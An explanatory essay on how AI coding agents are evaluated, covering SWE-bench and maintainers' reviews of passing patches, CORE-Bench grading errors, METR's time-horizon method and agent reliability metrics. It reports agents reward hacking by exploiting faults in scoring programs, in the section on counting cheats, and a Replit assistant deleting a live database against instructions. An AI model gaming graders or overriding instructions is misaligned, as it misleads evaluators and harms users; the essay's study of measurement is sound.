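A score of 80.3% is oddly high for a test with this many broken tasks. The engineers thought low-coverage tests were the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks. An agent that solved every sound task and passed all of these too would score only about 75%, so the best agents must have passed some tasks that the engineers considered unfair. Memorization seems a less likely explanation for Pro than for Verified. When OpenAI recommended Pro in February, it reported that signs of contamination were rarer and milder than in Verified, and that no model had reproduced a complete fix word for word.

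OpenAI competes on these benchmarks, so it isn't a neutral auditor. But anyone can inspect the public tasks it cites as examples, and its criticism applies to its own models' scores as much as to its rivals'.

### Maintainers' reviews of passing patches

OpenAI's engineers mostly examined whether the tests were fair, not whether patches that pass them are any good. In a study published in March, METR (2026) put that second question to four active maintainers, the people who normally decide it. They reviewed 296 patches that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, as if they were ordinary pull requests. Two of them maintain scikit-learn, one maintains the documentation generator Sphinx, and one maintains the testing tool pytest. The patches covered 95 of the 500 tasks and came from five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

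Maintainers are not perfectly consistent. To find out how many refusals were due to this, METR included 47 of the original human fixes without telling the maintainers which patches came from people. The projects had already merged all 47, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR divides each agent's acceptance rate by this figure, so an agent with a 34% acceptance rate gets an adjusted score of 50%. Patches that failed the automatic tests count as refusals.

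On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points below the automatic score, with a standard error of 2.7. The agents passed the tests on a little over half of the tasks, so maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass. Without the adjustment, the gap is 34.9 points.

The adjustment is reasonable but rests on only 47 patches, and METR's margins of error don't include the uncertainty in the 68%. The maintainers may also have recognized some of the human fixes from their projects' history and judged them more leniently, which would make the agents look worse by comparison. Still, the gap would disappear only if the maintainers had rejected well over half of the human fixes too.

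METR also asked the maintainers to rate how close each patch was to being mergeable. The human fixes averaged 90%. When METR counted any passing patch rated above 80% as a success, the agents' scores were still about half of their automatic scores, so minor details don't explain all the rejections.

The maintainers rejected patches for three main reasons. Some patches were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others resolved the issue but broke something else. A third group passed the tests without properly fixing the reported problem, most likely because the tests had low coverage.

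The reasons for failure varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches had faults in their core function. With Claude Opus 4, many failures shifted from failed tests to poor code quality alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved on code quality. GPT-5 wrote considerably worse code than the Anthropic models of the time, which its automatic score alone would not have shown. In this sample, then, code quality could improve with newer models.

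For forecasting, whether the gap between the automatic score and maintainers' acceptance is growing matters more than its size, because a constant gap is easy to correct for. METR found that acceptance rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the automatic score, but with a standard error of 5.5 the difference is not statistically significant by the usual standard. It shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that had been the best available at their release. Acceptance lagged further behind over time in pytest and Sphinx but seemed to catch up in scikit-learn. METR calls this weak evidence, and even that may overstate its strength. METR also could not draw a conclusion about the trend in time horizons calculated from these tasks, though it puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's at about 50 minutes by the automatic tests and 8 minutes by the maintainers'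 decisions.

METR had to assume that maintainers would refuse any patch that fails the tests. To check this, it showed them 31 failing patches for 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. This result can be reconciled with OpenAI's finding that many tests reject correct solutions, because OpenAI deliberately picked problems that a strong model kept failing. The flawed problems it found make up about 16% of the benchmark. One issue in 27 is compatible with a rate that high, particularly since METR did not choose the patches at random.

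### How much the refusals show

METR says it does not claim that agents are incapable of writing code that maintainers would merge. Each agent had one attempt and received no feedback, while human contributors usually revise a pull request after review. Better instructions might have prevented many of the rejections. The maintainers also lacked the automatic checks that normally run on a pull request, and their standards may change as AI-written code becomes more common. The study favoured the agents in one respect, because METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests.

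The lack of revision matters less if the aim is to measure autonomy, because an agent that needs a maintainer's comments to correct its work has not finished the job unaided. But by that standard most human programmers aren't autonomous either, and the maintainers rejected almost a third of human patches that their projects had already merged. A fairer comparison would give people and agents the same number of rounds of review and measure how much of the maintainers' time each took.

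METR's *Research Update* (2025), an earlier and much smaller study, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large projects, the JavaScript library stdlib-js and the Python testing tool Hypothesis. The tasks were harder than those in SWE-bench Verified. On average, they had taken the projects' maintainers 1.3 hours, and the human patches changed over 500 lines, compared with about 17 in the later study. The agent passed the human-written tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 points. METR's staff read 15 of the agent's patches closely and judged that none could be merged as it stood.

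Only four of those 15 patches had passed the human-written tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one did not do what the issue required. Patches that failed the human-written tests had problems with testing, documentation and formatting about as often, so passing was a poor guide to the rest of the work. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make a passing patch fit to merge, about a third of the time the original tasks took. If that is roughly right, the agent's work was useful but far from autonomous. But the estimate is very rough, because METR's staff compared the patches with the human versions rather than repairing them. The two projects also have unusually strict standards, and a start-up writing a prototype might have accepted much of the same code.

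Neither study covers recent models. The newest one the maintainers reviewed, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025. There is some evidence that the underlying problem persists. Snorkel AI hosts a leaderboard for SlopCodeBench, which requires agents to repeatedly extend their own code through 196 checkpoints across 36 problems. At its highest effort setting, GPT-6 Astra passes the core tests at 69% of checkpoints, passes all the tests at 32%, and meets the benchmark's strictest standard at 16%. Claude Opus 5.5 passes the core tests at 74% and meets the strictest standard at 14%. These are automatic tests on a different and harder kind of task, so they don't show how a maintainer would judge either model's patches. But they show that the newest agents can score several times higher on a lenient set of tests than on a thorough one.

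### When the benchmark understates the agent

Benchmark scores can also understate a model's ability, as happened with CORE-Bench, a benchmark from Narayanan and Kapoor's own group. In CORE-Bench, an agent receives the code and data behind a published scientific paper and must reproduce specific results. In the hardest version, the agent must also work out how to install and run the software. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% when the Princeton team tested it in late 2025 with their standard scaffold, CORE-Agent. About a week later, Nicholas Carlini, who had brought the two camps together for their joint essay, told them the model did far better with Claude Code instead.

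The team checked his results and published them as *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. Changing the scaffold raised the score from 42% to 78%, and correcting the grading raised it to 95%. Princeton's leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, still lists the automatic score of 78%, with the corrected score beside it.

Some grading errors came from the way the team allowed for random variation. It had run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within a range calculated from those runs. When all three runs gave the same number, the range had no width, and an agent whose answer differed by a tiny rounding error got no credit. Some questions were ambiguous, and agents that interpreted them in a valid way were marked wrong. One task was impossible because its dataset was no longer online. In all, the team changed the grade on eight tasks and removed one.

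These errors had gone unnoticed because the best agents scored only about 20% when the team built the benchmark. Weak agents failed before they reached an answer that the grader could misjudge. As agents improve, mistakes in the test probably account for a larger share of their remaining failures on most difficult tests.

The effect of the scaffold is harder to explain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also improved in Claude Code, from 44% to 62%, but Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 51% to 42%. The team suspected that Anthropic had tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or that detailed instructions which helped weaker models hindered stronger ones. In either case, anyone who relied on the original 42% would have underestimated the model's ability by a factor of two.

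In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) later reviewed the benchmark more thoroughly, reading the records of successful runs as well as failed ones. They found mistakes, such as wrong answers in the key, in 15 tasks. Another 20 tasks allowed shortcuts, for example because an output file that came with the paper's code contained the answer. The shortcuts did not explain the high scores. On a corrected set of 39 tasks, the best agent scored 100% and the next four each scored 97.4%. Agents did about as well on 19 further tasks, most of them from fields that the original benchmark had not covered.

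The scaffold still mattered a great deal, as GPT-5.4 scored 95% in Codex but only 51% in CORE-Agent. METR's finding that Claude Code and Codex did no better than its own scaffolds therefore doesn't hold for every scaffold.

The errors auditors find depend largely on whether they examine failures or successes. OpenAI's first audit and Carlini's corrections focused on failures, and both mainly found correct work that the grader had marked wrong. METR's maintainers looked almost entirely at successes and found bad work that the grader had marked right. Nadgir and colleagues looked at both. If a benchmark's developers fix grading errors only among failures, scores will tend to rise, because each fix can only add points.

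CORE-Bench also tests its target skill more fairly than SWE-bench does, because reproducing a number has a definite right answer and automatic grading therefore misses less of what a user would care about. But the original benchmark included only code that runs in under 45 minutes, and it asks for a few results rather than a whole paper. To see whether the skill carried over to ordinary use, Nadgir and colleagues ran a small randomized experiment in which five of them tried to reproduce results from 20 papers, with and without an agent. The agent roughly halved the time they needed. This is evidence of usefulness rather than autonomy, because a person worked with the agent throughout.

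### What a higher score supports

A substantial gain on SWE-bench Verified, measured with the same scaffold and well below the ceiling, is good evidence that a model has become better at finding and fixing small, clearly described faults in Python projects. Maintainers' reviews broadly support this, since the newer Anthropic models in METR's sample failed fewer tests and wrote better code. But METR's study also suggests that Brand and Denain overstated the case in 2025 when they wrote that saturation would be strong evidence that models can fix small to medium issues in Python projects autonomously. Models have now nearly saturated the benchmark, which establishes only that they can make its tests pass.

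A gain of a few points near the top of SWE-bench is very weak evidence of rising real-world autonomy. Engineers consider most of the remaining unsolved tasks unfair, and a model may pass them because its training data included the fix.

The percentage also overstates the share of real issues that an agent can handle alone. If METR's average gap applied, a 2025 agent that scored 60% would have produced mergeable patches for a little over a third of the tasks. Even that fraction overstates its autonomy, because the tests cannot identify which of the passing patches are good. Someone has to read them all, and for a 15-minute fix the reading may take much of the time the agent saved.

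Trend forecasters can accept that SWE-bench overstates what agents do unaided and still argue that agents are improving both on the benchmark and in unaided work, so the gap delays their forecasts by a year or two at most. METR thought in 2025 that agents might be improving at documentation and code quality about as fast as at the core work, though from a lower level. It also suggested that AI judges could provide a training signal for these qualities, as automatic tests do for correctness. The Princeton side can reply that METR's later data do not show the gap closing, and that even a maintainer's approval applies only to an issue that somebody else found, described and separated from the rest of the project. Higher SWE-bench scores are compatible with both positions because the benchmark contains almost none of the work they disagree about.

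## Measuring how long a task an agent can complete

Percentage scores, such as those on SWE-bench, stop rising once models solve nearly every task, and they don't show how far a model that fixes 15-minute bugs is from doing a week's work. METR designed the time horizon to avoid both problems by measuring the length of tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take people. Forecasters rely on it partly because it has grown steadily, from about two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to several hours for the best models of 2025.

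### From timed tasks to a single number

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's method with a suite of 170 tasks. Of these, 97 came from HCAST and seven from RE-Bench. The researchers wrote the other 66, each a single step of a programmer's work that takes between 1 and 30 seconds, such as choosing which of four files is most likely to contain a password. They added these because the earliest models failed at everything longer. A typical nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

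METR paid skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the longer tasks. They generally had the same instructions and tools as the agents, and on HCAST they earned bonuses for succeeding and being quick. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours counts as two hours long. If nobody completed a task under these conditions, researchers estimated its length, as they did for 21 tasks in the first suite. On RE-Bench, people instead had a fixed eight hours to get the best result they could, and an agent passes if it matches their average score.

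Each agent then attempts each task several times, and a program scores the attempts as passes or failures. Agents usually pass short tasks and fail long ones, so METR fits a falling S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to the results:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon and *β* is the steepness of the curve. When *t* equals *h*, the success rate is one half. METR finds the values of *h* and *β* that make the agent's actual results most likely, and gives less weight to each task that belongs to a large family of similar ones. The same curve gives the horizon at any other success rate *p*:

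horizon at *p* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*)

An agent's 50% success rate on tasks as long as its horizon comes partly from differences between the tasks, not only from luck. GPT-5's horizon on the first suite was about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

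### The horizon at higher success rates

Claude Opus 4.5's two horizons on the first suite, 289 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, determine its whole curve. Setting *p* to 0.8 in the second formula gives 27 = 289 × (1/4)^(1/*β*), so *β* is ln 4 / ln(289/27), or about 0.58. The curve is shallow, so doubling the length of a task from 289 minutes reduces the predicted success rate only from 50% to 40%, but the agent is reliable only on very short tasks.

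The table shows what the curve implies at higher success rates. For comparison, the last column assumes that the agent has the same risk of failure in each minute of the task, counted in the time a human would take. Its success rate would then have a half-life, halving each time the task length grows by a fixed amount, a possibility that *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) examines.

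| Success rate | Horizon on METR's curve | Horizon with a constant risk of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 h 49 min | 4 h 49 min |
| 80% | 27 min | 1 h 33 min |
| 90% | 7 min | 44 min |
| 95% | 2 min | 21 min |
| 99% | 7 seconds | 4 min |

The estimate that Opus 4.5 can do tasks that take people seven seconds with 99% reliability is not believable. The two curves agree at 50% reliability but differ by a factor of almost 40 at 99%, so the 99% estimate depends mostly on which curve the researcher assumes. The data can't show which curve is right, because the seven-second tasks are one-step questions that have little in common with the longer tasks.

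One of the paper's main authors estimated in a January note on the method's limitations (METR, 2026) that measuring 99% horizons would require about 300 very different tasks in each length range. The share of faulty tasks would also have to be far below 1%. If 2% were impossible, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

A model's 80% horizon can fall even if the model has got no worse at anything. METR's curve has only two parameters, so it can't fit the results for short and long tasks separately. If a model gets better at very long tasks, the curve flattens, which can shorten the 80% horizon. This may partly explain why Opus 4.5 had a slightly shorter 80% horizon than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. If so, the comparison is weaker evidence that reliability had stalled.

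METR expects time horizons at very high success rates to grow about as fast as those at lower rates, because the 50% and 80% horizons had nearly identical doubling times in the original paper (207 and 204 days). That is a reasonable guess, but the length of the horizons at high success rates still matters to anyone who wants to delegate work. METR notes that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, particularly if people can't easily check the results.

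### The growth of horizons since GPT-4

In January 2026, METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger suite of 228 tasks. These are some of the models that led the field when they came out:

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
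| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |

Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 with a time horizon of about 12 hours. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more.

To find the cause of the earlier growth, Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed attempts by GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a model from late 2024. Repeating an action that hadn't worked caused 12 of GPT-4's failures and two of o1's. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too early or submitting work without checking it, though its failures were on harder tasks than GPT-4's. The agents also had trouble telling whether a solution was correct when they had no test to run. The growth therefore reflects a real gain in one part of autonomy, recovering from errors that the computer reports, but the agents were still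 poor at finding unreported errors.

The rate of growth depends heavily on the starting date:

| Models released since | Doubling time, first suite | Doubling time, larger suite | Growth per year, larger suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The difference between growing 3.6 times and 17 times a year matters a great deal to a forecaster, and the evidence for the higher rate is fairly weak. METR gives a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023, but none for the period since 2024, which includes few models. The measured growth also depends on the choice of tasks. Moving to the larger suite lowered the original GPT-4's estimated horizon by 35% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made progress between them look faster even though neither model had changed.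 METR thinks the added tasks probably differ somewhat in difficulty from the old ones.

The faster pace may also be temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the January figures, predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, takes up a sizable share of companies' computing budgets. Companies can multiply their spending on reinforcement learning much faster while it is a small part of the budget. Kwa and colleagues had similarly suggested that training models to act as agents might give a one-time boost, but they thought it more likely than not that such training would speed up the trend.

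### The March correction

In March, METR found that its fitting procedure had mistakenly penalized steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow. For a strong model, a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task, so removing the penalty reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

METR (2026) then tested how much other choices matter, focusing on Opus 4.6. In one experiment, METR altered the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This made its record strictly better, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Like other models, Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very easy tasks, and a logistic curve can fit such failures only by becoming shallower. Without them, the curve was steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. Compared with the logistic curve, most of the other reasonable curves METR tried also gave recent models shorter 50%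 horizons and longer 80% horizons.

A handful of tasks can have a similar effect. When METR left out the tasks whose descriptions are public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from RE-Bench, where the model had made large gains on four problems. On one, the success rate rose from 0% for Opus 4.5 to 100% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized them. METR suspects instead that Opus 4.6 is good at optimization problems, which suggests that the 12-hour estimate partly reflects how many such problems the suite contains.

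The human times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest are likely to be overestimates. Correcting for this might reduce the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but METR can't rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

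These problems matter more for the horizon of a particular model than for the trend. Even a 40% reduction would erase only two to five months of progress at the rates METR has measured, which is less than one doubling. The 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 is too uncertain to cite as fact, but the corrections are far too small to explain a rise from minutes to hours.

### The ceiling and the scoring of cheating

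METR can find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50% only if the suite contains enough tasks that the model fails. The larger suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more and none longer than 30 hours. By February, METR (2026) had described it as nearly saturated. When METR added Mythos Preview on 8 May, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR excludes models above that limit when it fits the trend, and *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, does the same in its projections. The trend line therefore omits the strongest models and can't show whether growth sped up or slowed down once they arrived.

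Reward hacking makes long horizons even harder to measure. An agent that reward hacks gets a high score without doing the intended work, for example by exploiting a fault in the scoring program. METR removed or changed some tasks in January partly because they were easy to hack. It also uses language models, keywords and manual checks to find suspicious runs in each evaluation, and several people review those runs before settling the scores.

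METR could count a successful cheat as a failure, count it as a success or leave the run out. Counting cheats as failures may understate an agent's ability, because an agent that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly. If cheats count as successes, the horizon partly measures how well the agent can fool the grader. Leaving those runs out can also bias the horizon, because agents may cheat most on the tasks they find hardest.

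Near the ceiling, the choice of how to count cheating can change the result by more than any of METR's statistical corrections. Suppose an agent honestly completes half of its 16-hour tasks and passes another 15% by cheating. With a slope of 0.6, close to that of Opus 4.5, its horizon is 16 hours if cheats count as failures, 29 hours if METR leaves them out and 45 hours if they count as successes. With such a shallow slope, small changes in the success rate produce large changes in the horizon. For measuring autonomy, counting cheats as failures seems most sensible, since a person who has to check whether the agent really did the work is still supervising it.

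### Messier tasks and real issues

METR's tasks are less messy than most real work. They have stated goals, require no knowledge of a project's history, and involve no other people or agents. In most of them, a single mistake has no serious consequences. If correcting for these differences halved every time horizon, agents would reach a given milestone only one doubling time later, whereas if it halved the growth rate, the wait would be twice as long. Several experiments offer evidence on which is closer to the truth.

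Kwa and colleagues rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as whether a task came from real life, whether an early mistake could be irreversible and whether the environment changed while the agent worked. Among tasks of similar length, each additional point reduced agents' success rate by about eight percentage points. But agents improved about as quickly on messier tasks as on the others. On tasks shorter than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points in both groups between January 2023 and May 2025.

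This is some of the best evidence for the forecasters' view that agents are getting better at tidy and messy work together. However, the tasks had an average messiness of 3.2 out of 16, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. The experiment compared very tidy tasks with fairly tidy ones, so agents could still be improving much more slowly at research than at tasks like these.

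METR also tested agents on a few real issues from one of its own software projects. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to resolve them as the project's maintainers. One issue involved adding simple comments to ten files. A maintainer finished in about five minutes and a contractor in 93, while agents never fully completed it in about 30 attempts. Overall, the agents did roughly as well as the contractors' times would predict, and much worse than the maintainers' times would.

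A five-hour horizon therefore corresponds to work that would take a newcomer five hours. If the same ratios held for other projects, an experienced maintainer would do that work in 17 minutes to an hour. This conversion is very rough, because the ratios come from only four issues and the agents used models from 2024. Newer agents may be better at learning an unfamiliar project. The conversion still matters for AI research, because agents would have to replace people who know their own code extremely well.

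On SWE-bench Verified, the same method gave a doubling time of around 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. Errors in the human times probably explain some of the difference. METR counted fixes in the benchmark's "under 15 minutes" category as taking 3.9 minutes, but its engineers took an average of 33 minutes on the four they attempted. Weak models solve mostly easy tasks, so the low estimates made their horizons much too short and the later growth too steep. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of about 50 seconds on SWE-bench and over six minutes on METR's tasks, whereas o1's two horizons were similar. The SWE-bench results support exponential growth, but the doubling time is probably longer than 70 days.

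### Other domains

Horizons differ far more between kinds of work than between successive models. When METR applied the method to other domains, horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceived the screen poorly. The January note estimates Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at only about two minutes. METR still found similar exponential growth across domains.

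*WeirdML Time Horizons* independently applied the method to a different set of machine-learning problems and found a similar rate, with a doubling time of about five months for models released between June 2023 and February 2026. But language models estimated how long the problems would take people, so the result is weaker support than a second set of human timings would be.

Task length may not predict difficulty at all for some sets of tasks. SWE-Lancer consists of freelance programming jobs with real prices, and a job's price should be a decent guide to the hours it takes, but OpenAI found no correlation between price and a model's success rate. METR's note says the reason is still unclear. Either price is a worse guide to length than it seems, or length matters less on real jobs than on METR's tasks.

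The doubling time is usually measured in months, whatever the domain, which supports the forecasters. But nearly all the measured tasks have results that a program can score, so the agreement between domains is not evidence about work that can't be scored this way. The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter and more slowly growing horizons on real research tasks. Those data come from agents in use rather than from a controlled test.

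### Objections to the task suite

Critics of the time horizon mostly object that it depends on so few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks in METR's data were in the one-to-four-hour range, where the best models' horizons fell for much of 2025. The topics of those tasks are public, so a company could lengthen its model's horizon by training on similar material, possibly without intending to. The essay also argues that a horizon may add little information beyond an ordinary accuracy score.

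METR largely concedes that the suite is small. In a reply to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the paper's authors said the team had made roughly the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars. METR's main defence is that the trend is more trustworthy than any single estimate. If the suite contains easy tasks, every model's horizon will be too long by a similar factor and the trend's slope will barely change.

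This defence covers errors from an unlucky choice of tasks, but not errors from training on similar tasks. If companies train their newest models on tasks like METR's, only the newest models' measured horizons will be too long, and the trend will be too steep. The January note comes close to saying this. Any task that a program can grade can also be used for training, so a benchmark made of such tasks could avoid overestimating real performance only if they were more realistic than the companies' own training tasks, which is hard to achieve.

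The human timings are a second weak point. METR timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in the larger suite that take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. Random errors in these estimates matter little to the long-run trend, because the tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000. But Tom Cunningham, a researcher at METR, has noted that if the estimates for long tasks are consistently too high or too low, METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

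An opposite bias may make the recorded times too short, because METR counts only successful human attempts, and people who would have needed much longer often gave up. Of the 558 human attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, 286 succeeded. Kwa and colleagues calculated a time horizon for the people using the same method as for the models, and it was only about an hour and a half. They consider this artificially low, because the payment scheme encouraged contractors to abandon hard tasks and move on to easier ones. Still, it means that a model with a two-hour horizon is not necessarily less capable than a professional who can work for eight hours.

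A third objection concerns the chart's vertical axis, where each tenfold increase in human time takes up the same space. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyses METR's data and finds that human time is a good overall guide to how difficult a task is for AI, but that these equal steps are not equally difficult. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours. A straight line on the chart therefore doesn't mean that models' underlying ability is improving at a constant rate, and the next tenfold increase may be easier or harder than the last. METR agrees that human time is a very imperfect measure of difficulty for models.

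This objection doesn't clearly support the view that progress is slow. Models took about a year and a half to get from tasks of a few minutes to tasks of half an hour, and only about another year to reach five hours. If the second step was much harder, progress in 2025 was faster than the chart suggests.

### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgement

METR has since tried to measure longer tasks and the kind of work its earlier suites left out. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, presents new results. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, the update includes tasks that would take people far longer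 than those in the original suite, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

The update also includes tasks that depend on judgement and are relevant to AI research. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kapoor welcomed the more creative evaluations and said he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

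Designing a useful evaluation is part of METR's own work, and it resembles the decisions about what to study that Amdahl's law makes so important. Models that do very well on long programming tasks failed completely at it, which is the clearest support in METR's data for the view that judgement lags behind coding. This doesn't yet show that judgement is improving slowly, because models also scored close to zero on many coding tests shortly before they became good at them, and a forecaster could reasonably expect judgement to follow the same pattern. But coding improved under training with automatic rewards, which companies can't easily provide for a task that needs a METR researcher's opinion to score.

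## Repeated runs, reliability and cost

A time horizon is an average over many tasks and attempts, so it can't show whether an agent that completes a task once would complete it again. Researchers have to run the same task several times to find out.

Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of its runs. If each run independently has an 80% chance of success, the chance of eight successes in a row on a task is 0.8⁸, or about 17%. But an agent that always succeeds at 80% of tasks and always fails at the rest would also average 80%, and its chance of eight successes in a row on a randomly chosen task would be 80%. This second agent is much easier to delegate to, because its users can learn which tasks to keep for themselves.

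Real agents fall somewhere in between. τ-bench tests agents on simulated customer-service requests. *Build for reliability*, a newsletter essay, reports that the best agents completed fewer than half of τ-bench's retail tasks on a single run, and fewer than a quarter on all eight of eight runs. These results are old for this field. If the true figures were close to a half and a quarter, the runs were far from independent, because an agent with an independent 50% chance on each run would succeed eight times in a row on only 0.4% of tasks.

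### Twelve measures of reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough attempt so far to measure reliability separately from average success. Its categories come from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can be dangerous. The preprint covered 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the version for ICML, a machine-learning conference, covers 15.

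| Group | What it covers | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task | Outcome, mix of actions, order of actions, resources used |
| Robustness | Whether it copes with small changes | Tool faults, altered data formats, reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Whether its stated confidence is a good guide to its success | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score |
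| Safety | Whether it breaks rules, and how badly | Compliance, severity of harm |

Outcome consistency is the simplest metric. If an agent succeeds on a share *p* of its runs at a task, its score for that task is

(2*p* − 1)²

and the overall score is the average across tasks. Five successes in five runs score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because the metric is meant to ignore how capable the agent is.

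Robustness to reworded instructions is the agent's accuracy with the new wording divided by its accuracy with the original, capped at 1. If rewording reduces accuracy from 60% to 48%, the score is 0.8.

The Brier score requires the agent to state its confidence, *c*, after each task, on a scale from 0 to 1. With *y* equal to 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the score is

1 − average of (*c* − *y*)²

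An agent that is 90% confident loses only 0.01 when it is right but 0.81 when it is wrong.

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with the Brier score as the measure of predictability. In Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, GPT-5.2 completed 60.3% of the tasks and scored 0.80 for consistency, 0.92 for robustness and 0.69 for predictability, which average 0.81. Its confidence ratings were less useful than a constant, since a rating of 60% on every task would have scored about 0.76 for predictability.

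Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average can hide rare disasters. The paper mentions a real incident in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to. An agent that did this once in a thousand jobs would still have an excellent average. GPT-5.2 scored 0.97 for safety even though it broke a rule on about 5% of tasks, and the typical violation was between medium and high severity.

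The team ran each task five times, using 165 questions from GAIA and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. The GAIA questions require agents to browse the web, handle files and reason in several steps. The airline set originally had 50 tasks, but the team left out 24 in which earlier researchers had found errors. In further runs, the team reworded the instructions, made tools fail and changed the format of the data.

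Five runs are enough to show that an agent is very inconsistent, but not that it is dependable. An agent that fails a task 5% of the time will still pass all five runs, and get a perfect score, about 77% of the time. The team also used the least random output setting where possible, so agents may be less consistent in ordinary use.

### How far reliability lags

The Princeton University team's online dashboard, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, lists the scores of all 15 agents. The table below averages them for the five least accurate and five most accurate agents. Its last column shows how much smaller the shortfall from a perfect score is in the more accurate group.

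| Measure | Five least accurate | Five most accurate | Reduction in shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 33% | 77% | 66% |
| Overall reliability | 0.73 | 0.85 | 44% |
| Consistency | 0.73 | 0.79 | 20% |
| Predictability | 0.57 | 0.81 | 57% |
| Robustness | 0.90 | 0.95 | 53% |

Accuracy more than doubles between the two groups, while reliability rises by only 0.12. This comparison somewhat exaggerates how far reliability lags, because reliability starts at 0.73 and can rise by at most 0.27. The gap between the less accurate agents and a perfect score shrinks by two thirds for accuracy and a little under half for reliability in the more accurate group. The lag is clearest for consistency, where the gap shrinks by only a fifth.

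These groups differ in accuracy rather than age, so the table doesn't show a trend over time. Rabanser and colleagues compared reliability by release date over 24 months and found moderate gains on τ-bench and barely any on GAIA. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA. The tracker does not yet cover newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

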